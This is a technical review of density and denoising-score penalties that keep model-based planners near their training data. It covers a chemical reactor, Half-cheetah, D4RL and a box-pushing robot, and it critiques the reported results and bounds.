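The idea came from an earlier paper that shares two of its authors. *Improving Model-Based Control and Active Exploration with Reconstruction Uncertainty Optimization* (Di Palo and Valpola, 2018) trained an ordinary autoencoder to reproduce clean ten-step windows of states and actions, and took its reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliarity. An autoencoder that learned to copy any input would have zero error everywhere, so the method relied on the observation that networks rarely learn to copy inputs unlike their training data. On a simulated chemical process, a drone and a four-legged robot, plans with lower reconstruction error had smaller prediction errors. Adding noise in training removes the dependence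 on that observation, because copying a noisy input no longer minimises the error, and it also relates the network's correction of its input to the score.

### A chemical reactor

The first test used a simulated reactor that N. Lawrence Ricker published as a control problem in 1993. Two substances react in a single vessel to form a liquid product. Three valves control two feeds and an outlet, and ten measurements cover flows, pressure, liquid volume and composition. The task is to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour as fast as possible while keeping the pressure below the shutdown limit of 3,000 kPa.

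Boney and colleagues generated about half a million steps of data by running Ricker's conventional feedback controllers with randomly chosen targets. They trained a recurrent network to predict the next measurements, and a denoiser on five-step windows with added noise of standard deviation 0.03 in scaled units. The planner planned 30 hours ahead in 300 steps, choosing 900 valve settings. It started from the sequence that the conventional controllers produced on the learned model, then took 10,000 steps of Adam to bring production, pressure and outlet composition towards their targets. The simulator then executed each plan without replanning.

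Without the penalty, the plan moved the valves abruptly. The measurements soon diverged from the predictions, and the pressure exceeded its limit. With the penalty, the measurements stayed close to the predictions, and the plant reached its targets in about ten hours, much sooner than under the conventional controllers.

The paper presents this one scenario as curves without error figures, but the contrast is clear. The penalised plan beat the conventional controllers that produced all the training data, so the penalty did not reduce the planner to imitation. The unpenalised plan failed even though the plant had only three controls and there was plenty of data. Evidently, a long plan that runs without correction lets an optimiser exploit a model even when each step offers few choices.

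### Half-cheetah with a well-trained model

The other experiments use standard simulated robots. In Half-cheetah, a two-legged runner with six motorised joints earns reward for forward speed over episodes of 1,000 steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) introduced the baseline, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). Each network in its ensemble predicts a probability distribution over the next state, and the planner evaluates an action sequence by running many sampled futures through the ensemble. PETS matched leading methods that learn without a model, and on Half-cheetah it needed an eighth as much experience as one of them, Soft Actor-Critic.

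PETS therefore already has some protection against model errors, and Boney and colleagues tested whether a density penalty would add to it. They trained three PETS models for 300 episodes each and ran every planner for five episodes on each model. Their follow-up paper added a result for the energy network DEEN.

| Planner | Penalty | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CEM | none | 10,955 ± 2,865 |
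| CEM | denoising error | 12,967 ± 3,216 |
| Adam | none | failed |
| Adam | denoising error | 12,796 ± 2,716 |
| CEM | DEEN energy | 13,052 ± 2,814 |

The clearest result is for Adam, where the penalty's effect is obvious without a statistical test. Without the penalty, Adam chose actions that drove the simulator into unstable states, so the ensemble alone was not enough to stop a gradient-based planner from choosing such actions. With the penalty, Adam did about as well as penalised CEM.

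CEM's gain of 18% is less certain, because the spreads are larger than the difference. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 15 independent episodes, the gap of 2,012 is about 1.8 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in twelve. But episodes that share a model are not really independent. If most of the spread comes from differences between the three models, each planner effectively has three observations instead of fifteen. Comparing each model's scores with and without the penalty would remove the effect of those differences, but the papers give only the overall averages.

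### Learning from scratch

In the remaining experiments, the robot starts with no model. It acts at random for one or more episodes, then trains a dynamics model and a denoiser on the data it collected. It uses them to plan its actions in the next episode, adds the new data and retrains. Boney and colleagues used a single network for the dynamics model instead of an ensemble, planned 25 to 35 steps ahead, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

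| Task | Goal | Controls | Measurements | Result with denoising penalty, compared with PETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | swing a pole up and balance it | 1 | 5 | same final return, reached sooner |
| Reacher | bring a robot arm to a point | 7 | 17 | same final return, reached sooner |
| Pusher | push an object to a target | 7 | 20 | similar throughout |
| Half-cheetah | run forward | 6 | 19 | much faster at first |
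| Ant | run forward on four legs | 8 | 111 | much faster at first |

On the two running tasks, the robot found an effective gait within a couple of episodes, and Adam with the penalty did best. On a shortened Half-cheetah task, the method also learned faster than MB-MPO, which trains a policy to adapt quickly to any of several learned models. That comparison is less rigorous because it compares three new runs with curves from the MB-MPO paper, which omit the first 20 episodes.

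Part of the early lead over PETS comes from extra training rather than the penalty. Chua and colleagues' version made five passes through the data after each episode, whereas Boney and colleagues made between 100 and 1,000. Boney and colleagues tested the effect of the extra training separately, using CEM throughout. With it, a single model without the penalty learned almost as well as the PETS ensemble. Adding the penalty improved learning further, and only this further improvement is evidence for the penalty.

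The follow-up paper reports no improvement from either penalty on Cartpole, Reacher and Pusher when the models were already trained, and attributes this to their low-dimensional action spaces. That is reasonable for Cartpole, where the model is accurate after a few episodes and the planner stays within the data anyway. But Reacher and Pusher have seven controls each and Half-cheetah has six, so the number of controls cannot be the whole explanation. The form of the reward may matter more. The cost in the arm tasks is a distance, which cannot fall below zero, so a false prediction can overstate the reward only by a limited amount, whereas the predicted running speed in Half-cheetah has no upper limit. Half-cheetah episodes are also much longer, at 1,000 steps compared with 150 in the arm tasks.

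The designer also has to tune the penalty for each task. With CEM, the weight $\alpha$ ranged from 0.001 for Cartpole to 2 for Half-cheetah, partly because rewards come on different scales. The noise level $\sigma$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.4. Changing $\sigma$ also changes the size of the penalty, because the denoising error of a perfect denoiser grows with $\sigma^4$ for a given score. Boney and colleagues list $\alpha$, $\sigma$ and Adam's learning rate as the most important settings. Choosing them takes trial runs, which is a drawback for a method whose main advantage is that it needs little experience.

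A much simpler density model worked less well than the denoiser. On the shortened Half-cheetah task, Boney and colleagues fitted one normal distribution to all past states and actions, treating every coordinate as independent, and used its log density as the penalty. This penalty helped in the first few episodes, where Adam with no penalty failed completely, but the planner then kept returning to the same poor solution. A likely reason is that the distribution is densest at the average posture and torque, and a running animal may never take the average posture. The distribution also ignores which torques go with which postures. The denoiser can represent both the cycle of postures and the torques that go with them, and it gave good returns after very few episodes.

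### The cost to exploration

After about ten episodes the penalised planner stopped improving, and it never reached the level that PETS attains with longer training. Boney and colleagues attribute this to a lack of exploration. The planner stays near past data, so the new data resemble the old, and the retrained denoiser again assigns a low penalty to much the same behaviour. It penalises a new, faster gait only because that gait differs from past data. PETS happens to explore more because CEM leaves some random variation in its plans.

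To test this explanation, the researchers added random noise to the planned actions during training. Long-run returns rose greatly, which supports the explanation, although the researchers describe the experiment as preliminary. A NeurIPS 2019 referee thought the result too interesting to leave in the supplement, and objected to the paper's statement that exploration was outside its scope, since the penalty discourages exploration.

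The returns of around 13,000 on Half-cheetah came from models trained on 300 episodes that ordinary CEM had collected without any density penalty. The penalty then helped the planner use this broad experience well. When the penalty was applied during data collection from the start, progress stalled early. An engineer could reasonably gather data without the penalty, or with a weak version, and increase it once the robot has to perform.

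The planner can also use the same measure to explore, by maximising it. Di Palo and Valpola began with 10,000 random steps and collected 15,000 more, either at random or by following plans whose reconstruction error was well above average. They then retrained the dynamics model from scratch and measured its squared prediction error on 100 trajectories. On the chemical process, the error was 26.2 after directed exploration and 44.8 after random exploration. On the drone it was 7.6 against 10.3, and on the four-legged robot 6.4 against 7.5, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. For machines that must explore cautiously, they suggest a limit on unfamiliarity.

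Boney and colleagues recommend their method for real control tasks where safe exploration matters. The referee pointed out that the method does not limit how far a robot can move from its original data over many rounds of planning. Each round may depart a little from past data, and the new trajectories then join the data used to measure unfamiliarity in the next round. A robot could therefore reach a speed or a pressure that breaks it through a series of small steps, each of them familiar. A fixed denoiser, trained once on data known to be safe, would not drift in this way, but it would also prevent the robot from learning anything far from those data. A real safety limit has to come from somewhere else, such as an explicit bound on pressure in the planner's objective.

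### Replacing denoising error with an energy

Having criticised their own use of denoising error to rank CEM's candidates, Boney and colleagues trained a DEEN for the follow-up and maximised

$$\sum_{\tau} \big[\, r(s_\tau, a_\tau) - \alpha\, E(s_\tau, a_\tau, s_{\tau+1}) \,\big].$$

The energy is computed over a state, an action and the state that follows. In the first paper's robot experiments, the denoiser received states and actions but apparently not the resulting states. Including the next state helps when the model predicts an impossible jump from an ordinary posture, because the jump can look unfamiliar even if the posture and torques do not. The experiments with this energy all used CEM because it took far less computation than Adam.

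With the pre-trained models, DEEN scored 13,052, 85 points more than CEM with denoising error. The difference is about 3% of the standard deviation of either result, so it gives no reason to prefer either method. The criticism of denoising error is mathematically correct, but the flaw made no measurable difference on this task. PETS plans for a robot that is already running probably stay on the slopes of the data density around one well-populated region, where denoising error and energy give similar rankings.

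The evidence for DEEN is stronger when the robot learns from scratch. On Half-cheetah, DEEN did best of the methods compared and reached a good gait in 20,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of simulated experience. On Ant, the robot walked reasonably well after 4,000 steps, a little over three minutes. Returns kept rising from episode to episode, but PETS and the best model-free methods overtook DEEN on Half-cheetah with longer training. Boney and colleagues again suspect a lack of exploration and suggest using the energy as a novelty bonus.

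These gains are hard to credit to the energy alone, because the inputs, network sizes and training schedule also changed. On Half-cheetah the robot now began with three episodes of random movement, and the energy network had five hidden layers of 500 units, compared with three of 200 in the earlier denoiser. The noise level rose to 0.37 on Half-cheetah and 0.9 on Ant. The results were most sensitive to the noise level, the weight and the number of training passes. A test that changed only the penalty would show how much the energy contributed.

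### What later work took up

NeurIPS accepted the denoising paper in 2019, and the meta-reviewer asked for tests with other kinds of dynamics model. Since then, many models have come to predict features that a large pre-trained network extracts from camera images, but planning with them is still fragile. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for comparing such models, reports that even modest shifts away from the training data substantially reduce planning performance.

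The closest successor is *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (Jing and Boularias, 2025). They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a random code and reconstructs the input from that code, on image features from the same data as the world model. They then added a penalty to CEM's objective at every step, proportional to the reconstruction error of the predicted features. The tasks were pushing a pile of grains, pushing a rope and moving a cloth. They scored each task by the distance between the final and desired arrangements of particles, averaged over five scenes.

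| Task | No penalty | Weight 0.125 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.375 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grains | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 8.246 | 6.109 |

Lower scores are better. For the headline comparison, Jing and Boularias used the best weight for each task, which gives improvements of 7%, 27% and 42%. These are probably too high, because the best of four noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. The cloth scores rise and fall as the weight increases, which suggests that averages over five scenes are very noisy. Still, 11 of the 12 penalised settings beat no penalty, so the benefit looks real. The method is not derived from log density. Jing and Boularias also acknowledge the same drawback that appeared in 2019, a bias against states the model has not seen.

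Agrawal and colleagues tried to repair the model instead of restraining the planner. They searched for small changes to recorded states and actions that most increased the model's prediction error, then trained the model on the altered examples. Success with gradient-based planning rose from 68% to 98% on their maze task, from 80% to 96% on Wall and from 76% to 92% on a block-pushing task, equalling or beating CEM on all three. They also added the planner's own trajectories to the training data, with a simulator correcting the outcomes. Success rose on the maze but did not change on the other two tasks, although it should have risen on all three if sparse data were the main problem. Their explanation is that the model's gradients were too rough for the planner to follow. A density penalty does not smooth those gradients, though it might still steer the planner away from the worst regions.

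None of this later work cites the 2019 papers. Suh, Yang and colleagues (2023) don't cite them either, but in *Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* they arrived at almost the same objective of reward plus log density. They also used Adam as the optimiser, but they trained a network to output the score directly, so their planner follows the gradient of the log density instead of minimising the denoising error.

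## Distance to the data as a measure of uncertainty

Suh and colleagues derived their objective from distance to the data. They wanted a measure of uncertainty that a gradient-based planner could reduce to get back to the data, and that would not understate the surrogate's real error. The distance to the nearest training example is a natural candidate. A smoothed version of it equals the negative log density of the noisy data, apart from a scale factor and a constant, so a network trained by denoising score matching can supply its gradient.

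### A soft minimum over the examples

Let the training examples be $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Half the squared distance from a candidate $x$ to the nearest one is

$$d(x)^2 = \min_i \tfrac12\|x - x_i\|^2.$$

This function has a kink wherever two examples are equally near. Suh and colleagues remove the kinks by replacing the minimum with a soft minimum:

$$d_\sigma(x)^2 = -\sigma^2 \log \sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) + C,$$

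where $C$ is a constant that keeps the result positive. The nearest example contributes the largest term to the sum. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the other terms become negligible and the soft minimum approaches the ordinary one.

The same sum appears in the density of the noisy data. If $n$ is the number of dimensions,

$$p_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{N(2\pi\sigma^2)^{n/2}} \sum_i \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

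Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\sigma^2$ gives

$$-\sigma^2 \log p_\sigma(x) = d_\sigma(x)^2 - C + \sigma^2\left[\log N + \tfrac{n}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)\right].$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $x$. At a fixed noise level, a planner that reduces the smoothed distance is therefore also raising the log density. (The paper has $\log(2\pi\sigma)$ in the constant, a slip that affects no gradient.)

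Take two examples on a line, at $-1$ and $+1$, and set $C$ to zero. The smoothed distance is then $\frac12(x^2+1) - \sigma^2\log\big(2\cosh(x/\sigma^2)\big)$.

| $x$ | Exact $d^2$ | Smoothed, $\sigma = 0.5$ | Smoothed, $\sigma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.327 | −0.193 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.120 | −0.188 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.000 | −0.127 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| 4 | 4.500 | 4.500 | 4.500 |

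Smoothing barely changes the distance far from the data, but changes it a great deal between the examples. With $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed distance is lowest at 0, where there are no data, because the two bumps in the density have merged into one.

Density depends on how often an example appears in the data, but exact distance does not. If the data held ten copies of the example at $+1$ instead of one, the exact distance would not change. The smoothed distance near $+1$ would fall by $\sigma^2\log 10$, which is 0.58 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 0.02 at $\sigma = 0.1$, so repeated examples have little effect on it when there is little smoothing.

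Goo and Niekum (2022), in *Know Your Boundaries*, point out that good actions may make up a small part of a data set, so a penalty favouring frequent actions can keep them from being chosen. They train a score-based model of the recorded actions and use it to rule out any action whose estimated density is below a threshold. Their method treats all actions above the threshold the same, whether rare or common.

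### Where descent on the distance ends

Suh and colleagues prove a property they call *data stability*. A planner that starts at a random point and only reduces the smoothed distance almost surely ends on a training example, provided that $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero in stages and the step sizes are suitable.

Descent can stop only where the gradient of the smoothed distance is zero, and at such a point the best denoiser would return $x$ unchanged. Since that denoiser returns a weighted average of the examples, $x$ must be one too, and it approaches the nearest example as $\sigma$ falls. In the two-point case the condition is $x = \tanh(x/\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$ the only solution is 0. Descent ends at $\pm 0.70$ when $\sigma = 0.9$, at $\pm 0.96$ when $\sigma = 0.7$, and within 0.001 of the examples when $\sigma = 0.5$.

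The midpoint still satisfies the equation at every noise level, since it is equally far from both examples. But when $\sigma$ is below 1, it is a maximum of the smoothed distance, so descent from a random start will not converge to it. This is an improvement on minimising the denoising error, which can have a minimum at such a midpoint.

The proof of data stability leaves out the reward, so it guarantees that the candidate returns to the data only when the reward does not pull harder than the penalty. Near an example, a penalty of $\beta d^2$ pulls the candidate back with a force of $\beta$ times its distance from that example. If the surrogate's predicted reward rises with slope $k$ away from the example, the two forces balance at a distance of $k/\beta$. A false slope of 5 with $\beta = 0.5$ would hold the candidate 10 units from the data.

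### Bounding the surrogate's error

Distance also gives a bound on how wrong the surrogate can be. Write $f$ for the true function, $\hat f$ for the surrogate, and $e(x) = \|f(x) - \hat f(x)\|$ for the size of the error. Suppose that this error changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Such an $L$ is a *Lipschitz constant* of the error. If $x_c$ is the example nearest to $x$, then

$$e(x) \;\le\; e(x_c) + L\,\|x - x_c\| \;=\; e(x_c) + \sqrt2\, L\, d(x).$$

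The $\sqrt2$ is there because $d^2$ is half the squared distance. To bring in the smoothed distance, note that an average of $N$ exponentials cannot exceed the largest of them, so $d(x)^2 \le d_\sigma(x)^2 - C + \sigma^2\log N$. Substituting this gives

$$e(x) \;\le\; e(x_c) + \sqrt2\, L\,\sqrt{d_\sigma(x)^2 - C + \sigma^2 \log N}.$$

The paper's main text prints $\sqrt{2L}$ where its appendix derives $\sqrt2\,L$, and the printed version is false in general. If the data contain a single example, at which the surrogate is exact, and the error grows by 8 per unit of distance, then one unit away the error is 8 and $d$ is 0.71. The correct bound gives 8, but the printed one gives 2.8, which is less than the actual error. *Conditional Diffusion Model with OOD Mitigation as High-Dimensional Offline Resource Allocation Planner* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the correct factor and uses the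 same distance in planning how a wireless network shares out its transmission slots.

The bound is hard to use because $L$ is rarely known. Suh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating $L$ from the data by taking pairs of examples and dividing the difference in their errors by the distance between them. Statistical methods can then put a confidence limit on the largest such slope. But all of these slopes are measured between existing examples, and the bound matters most in regions without data.

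One of their own test problems shows how badly the estimated bound could fail. A point moves across a plane by exactly the displacement the planner commands, except inside a circular pit, where it cannot move at all. The data contain nothing from inside the pit, and a model trained on them learns the simple rule almost perfectly. The measured slopes are therefore close to zero, and the estimated bound would imply that the pit is safe to cross. In fact, the error jumps at the pit's edge from about zero to the full length of the commanded step, so no finite $L$ is valid there.

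Computing the exact distance also requires going through the whole data set for every query, and one of the experiments had a million examples. A score network avoids that work but loses the guarantees. It gives the gradient but not the distance itself, so the planner cannot evaluate the bound for a finished plan. Data stability then holds only to the extent that the learned score is accurate. Suh and colleagues found in tests that the learned score was poor at very low noise levels, and that even at $\sigma = 0.2$ it was wrong far from the data.

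A network could learn the distance itself, but the network's gradient might be useless to a planner. Adding a ripple of $0.01\cos(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its gradient by as much as 10. This is a good reason to train on the gradient if the optimiser will follow it.

### Score-guided planning

The resulting algorithm, score-guided planning (SGP), maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) + \beta\sigma^2 \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\sigma(s_t, a_t),$$

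where the states come from unrolling the learned dynamics model. The planner converts the score at each step into changes of action through the model's derivatives, as in the gradient formula of Boney and colleagues, and Adam updates the whole sequence. The program treats the score as a constant when differentiating, so the planner climbs the log density and never the denoising error.

One network handles many noise levels. The planner lowers $\sigma$ in stages, for example from 0.2 to 0.01 in ten stages, to combine the wide coverage of high noise with the detail of low noise. The weight $\beta\sigma^2$ on the log density falls 400-fold over those stages, but the pull towards the data does not fade, because $\sigma^2$ times the score is the denoiser's correction.

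Too much noise is also dangerous, because the score then points to the average of all the data, which in the pit problem lies in the pit. Suh and colleagues recommend testing the score network before using it for control, by following the score alone and checking whether the points land on the data.

The density covers one state and action at a time, so SGP can join pieces of different demonstrations. Given demonstrations from bottom left to top right and from top left to bottom right, it planned a new route from bottom left to bottom right. A density over whole trajectories might have penalised that route heavily.

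### Why ensembles can trap a gradient

An ensemble's disagreement is not tied to the data in this way. Suppose that two models agree at the only training example, $x = 0$, and that elsewhere their predictions differ by $x(3-x)$. The predictions also agree at $x = 3$, by accident, so gradient descent on the disagreement from any starting point above 1.5 ends there if it does not overshoot. With more models, they are unlikely to all agree exactly at such a point, but accidental dips in the disagreement remain, and a gradient-based planner can settle in one. A gradient-free planner may jump out.

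*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2021) compared six ensemble penalties with the model's true prediction error on two simulated robots, the half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. On data recorded from other policies, the rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the true error was 0.82 for the half-cheetah and 0.79 for the hopper. Penalties that worked well could assign low uncertainty far from the training data, which is useful if the model generalises there. On trajectories from policies that had exploited the model, the correlation fell to 0.61 for the half-cheetah but stayed at 0.79 for the hopper, so ensemble disagreement can become less informative when an optimiser exploits the model.

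### Cart-pole and the D4RL benchmark

In the first experiment, Suh and colleagues used a 60-step plan to swing up a pole on a cart. They trained the model on a million random samples from a limited range of states. Without a penalty, the plan left that range and failed when executed. SGP's plan stayed within the range and succeeded, at much lower true cost than the alternatives. With an ensemble of six models as the penalty, CEM eventually found better plans than Adam, which the researchers take as a sign that Adam was stuck in false minima.

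CEM was also much slower than the gradient-based planners, but it drew only ten candidates per round, so this result is weak evidence about CEM in general. The researchers also tried having CEM minimise a learned distance, but they could not train the distance network well in a reasonable time.

D4RL is a standard collection of recorded data for offline reinforcement learning. Its scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert policy gets 100. In the table, "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data add recordings from an expert. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions and ignores reward. Diffuser generates whole plans with a diffusion model.

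| Data | Robot | Behaviour cloning | MOPO | Conservative Q-learning | Diffuser | SGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Half-cheetah | 2.1 | 35.4 | 35.4 | – | 31.3 |
| Random | Hopper | 1.6 | 11.7 | 10.8 | – | 12.3 |
| Random | Walker2d | 9.8 | 13.6 | 7.0 | – | 15.6 |
| Medium | Half-cheetah | 42.6 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 42.8 | 46.6 |
| Medium | Hopper | 52.9 | 28.0 | 58.5 | 74.3 | 60.6 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 75.3 | 17.8 | 72.5 | 79.6 | 36.2 |
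| Medium-expert | Half-cheetah | 55.2 | 63.3 | 91.6 | 88.9 | 61.6 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 52.5 | 23.7 | 105.4 | 103.3 | 109.2 |
| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 107.5 | 44.6 | 108.8 | 106.9 | 103.0 |

SGP's results are somewhat weaker than Suh and colleagues suggest when they call it comparable to the state of the art. It has the best score on the hopper task with medium-expert data, 109.2. But Diffuser beats it on four of the six tasks they share, and conservative Q-learning has a higher average over all nine, 59.3 against 52.9. On Walker2d with medium data, SGP scores less than half of what simply copying the actions in the data achieves.

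A short planning horizon may be part of the reason. SGP planned only five steps ahead on these tasks, and a walking robot can take longer than that to lose its balance. But the hopper can also fall over, and SGP did well on that task.

The paper puts most weight on the comparison with MOPO, the ensemble method, which SGP beats on seven of nine tasks. That comparison is unfair to MOPO. MOPO's score of 17.8 on Walker2d comes from the original paper, *MOPO* (2020), which used an early version of the data. According to *RAMBO-RL* (2022), the later version contains better-performing behaviour. *Constrained Latent Action Policies for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists a published result of 84.1 for MOPO on the same task and reports 78.0 from its own run. Tuning also affects results. Lu and colleagues improved on an earlier hand-tuned method by 43% with one setting for all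 environments. The D4RL results therefore do not establish that the score is a better penalty than ensemble disagreement.

### Planning in pixels and pushing a box

The next test gives much stronger support for using gradients. A dot moves in a plane, and the planner receives only a 32 by 32 greyscale image of it. The action is also a 32 by 32 image, and a weighted average of its pixels determines how the dot moves. A plan of 15 steps therefore has 15,360 numbers to adjust. The table compares the predicted cost of each planner's plan with its actual cost when carried out.

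| Planner | Predicted cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| SGP | 88 | 125 |
| Adam, no penalty | 0.8 | 1,862 |
| Adam with an ensemble | 4,032 | 1,380 |
| CEM with an ensemble | 2,245 | 2,902 |

The unpenalised planner found images with a calculated cost of almost zero, but the real cost was over 2,000 times higher. With an ensemble, neither planner found a plan with a low cost, even by the model's own calculation. SGP's calculated cost was off by about 40%, and its real cost was less than a tenth of any other planner's.

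The decisions were easier than the count of 15,360 suggests, because each action image affects the dot only through two numbers. The experiment mainly tested whether the score could keep thousands of pixels close to the pattern of the training images while the planner adjusted the simple movement those pixels encode, and the score did this very well.

The last experiment used a real robot, which pushed a box to line it up with a target. About 100 demonstrations gave a tiny data set of 750 recorded transitions. The model predicted the positions of markers fixed to the box. The distances between these markers cannot change because the box is rigid, but without the penalty the predicted distances soon became distorted. The penalty kept the predictions close to the shape of a rigid box, although nobody had programmed that constraint.

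For each of three goals, the final cost averaged over five trials was between 7.7 and 9.1 with SGP and between 36 and 61 without the penalty. All three goals used the same demonstrations, since only the reward had to change. The comparison did not include an ensemble, so it shows that a penalty helps but not which penalty is best.

### When extrapolation would be right

The first limitation Suh and colleagues list is that SGP discourages extrapolation by construction, even when the networks have learned a rule that holds beyond the data. They defend this with the pit problem, in which an ensemble trained outside the pit was confident in the simple rule. Its planner drove straight into the pit and got stuck, while SGP went round. But if the empty region had been ordinary ground, the ensemble would have been right and SGP's detour would have been pointless. The data are identical in the two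 cases, so no penalty computed from them alone can be used to determine whether a detour is needed.

In the pit problem, values of the weight $\beta$ between 0.01 and 1 worked well. At higher values the planner hardly moved, and at lower values it entered the pit. On D4RL the researchers chose $\beta$ separately for different environments.

Planning also takes 1 to 2 seconds per iteration, which is too slow for most robots that must react as they move. The researchers suggest training a policy with the same objective so that the computation happens beforehand. Gradients through the model can become unstable over long horizons, but a short horizon leaves out rewards that come late. The researchers had not tested the method on systems whose outcomes are partly random.

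### Other uses of the score in offline reinforcement learning

*Score Regularized Policy Optimization through Diffusion Behavior* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy in advance, adding the score of the recorded actions to the gradient that trains it. The finished policy needs no diffusion sampling, and on locomotion tasks it produced actions more than 25 times faster than leading diffusion-based methods. *SMAC* (2026) applies the score to the value estimate instead, using a score network that favours actions from high-return trajectories over average ones.

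*Behavioral Score Diffusion* (2026) uses stored examples instead of a trained network. It weights each recorded action sequence by its distance from the current plan, much as the exact formula does, and by how well the sequence's starting state and outcome match the task.

Some methods use distance without penalising the planner for it. Meng and colleagues replace the smoothed distance with a reconstruction error on batches of training data. This affects how their diffusion model learns, but their planning algorithm has no penalty for moving away from the data. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses distance to set how pessimistic the dynamics model should be. The model learns to predict next states about as bad as the worst one within a chosen radius of the recorded next state.

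The conservative denoising score-based algorithm of Liu, Yang and Li (2024), in *CDSA*, leaves the original training alone and corrects a finished policy's actions as it runs. One network learns the score with respect to the action, and another learns it with respect to the state. A third network, an inverse dynamics model, finds an action that would move the robot towards the more familiar state. The corrected action is

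$$a = a_0 + K_1\, \Delta a + K_2\, I(s, s + \Delta s),$$

where $a_0$ is the policy's own choice, $\Delta a$ and $\Delta s$ are the two scores, $I$ is the inverse model, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ are weights.

Liu and colleagues applied this to two existing methods, IQL and POR. On nine D4RL locomotion tasks, the average result rose from 57.7 to 61.9 for IQL and from 61.6 to 65.1 for POR. More than half of IQL's gain came from one task, the hopper with random data, where the result rose from 10.8 to 30.9. On six tasks where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze, IQL improved from 56.6 to 68.5 and POR from 79.6 to 83.2. Both weights need tuning, although setting them equal often works. The method also requires continuous actions, because it moves each action a small distance in the direction of the score.

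## Whether better density estimates give better policies

Most studies of density penalties use a single estimator, so they cannot show how much the results depend on its quality. Tumay, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization*, tested five estimators inside the same offline learning method, GORMPO. They measured how well each estimator separates familiar from unfamiliar data and how good the resulting policy is.

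### A penalty with a threshold

GORMPO trains a policy on short runs of experience that a learned dynamics model generates. At each generated step, it takes the log density of the action $a$ together with the predicted next state $s'$, and lowers the predicted reward $\hat r$:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s',a), \qquad u(s',a) = \tanh\big(\max(\tau - \log p_\theta(s',a),\, 0)\big).$$

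Here $p_\theta$ is the learned density, $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, and $\tau$ is a threshold that 1% of held-out data fall below. There is no penalty above the threshold. Below it, the penalty rises steeply and then levels off, because tanh never exceeds one. The penalty is $0.46\lambda$ when the log density is 0.5 below the threshold, $0.76\lambda$ when it is 1 below, and $0.995\lambda$ when it is 3 below.

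This penalty is zero for all familiar outcomes, so unlike $\alpha \log p(x)$, it does not pull the policy towards the most common behaviour in the data. It is also almost the same for an outcome somewhat outside the data as for an absurd one. On a medical task, the capped penalty gave much better results than one that kept rising linearly. The cap would be a drawback for a gradient-based planner, because once the penalty has levelled off, a small step back towards the data barely reduces it.

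Other threshold penalties have no such cap. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) measures unfamiliarity by the distance to neighbouring examples. Its penalty is zero in dense regions, and outside them the penalty's weight also grows, from half a base value towards twice that base value.

GORMPO's density leaves out the state before the action, so an impossible jump from one ordinary posture to another can still get a high density score. Tumay and colleagues describe their density as a measure of coverage, not of the model's accuracy.

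### What the guarantee requires

Let $\eta(\pi)$ be the true long-run return of a policy $\pi$, and $\tilde\eta(\pi)$ its penalised return in the learned model. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The main theorem states that

$$\tilde\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\lambda\,\epsilon_{\text{density}} + \epsilon_{\text{reward}} + \gamma c\,\epsilon_{\text{approx}}\Big), \qquad \lambda = \gamma c\, C.$$

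It rests on four assumptions:

- Rewards never exceed $r_{\max}$ in size, so no return can exceed $c = r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
- The dynamics model's error at each step is at most $C$ times the average penalty $u$ that the true density would give, plus a constant $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$.
- The learned log density is within $\epsilon_{\text{density}}$ of the true one at every state and action.
- The learned reward is within $\epsilon_{\text{reward}}$ of the true one at every state and action.

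The proof compares the model with the real environment one step at a time. An error in the predicted next state can distort the estimate of later rewards by at most $c$ times the size of the error. The assumption about the dynamics model limits this distortion to $cCu$ plus a constant. With $\lambda = \gamma c C$, the penalty is large enough to cover the part that depends on $u$. GORMPO computes the penalty from the learned density, which changes $u$ by at most $\epsilon_{\text{density}}$. Adding up the discounted steps multiplies the remaining errors by $1/(1-\gamma)$.

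A policy that performs well in the penalised model performs at least that well in reality, less a fixed allowance for error. A companion theorem shows that the best policy in the penalised model does nearly as well as any policy that stays almost entirely in dense regions. This guarantee does not extend to comparisons with better policies that leave those regions.

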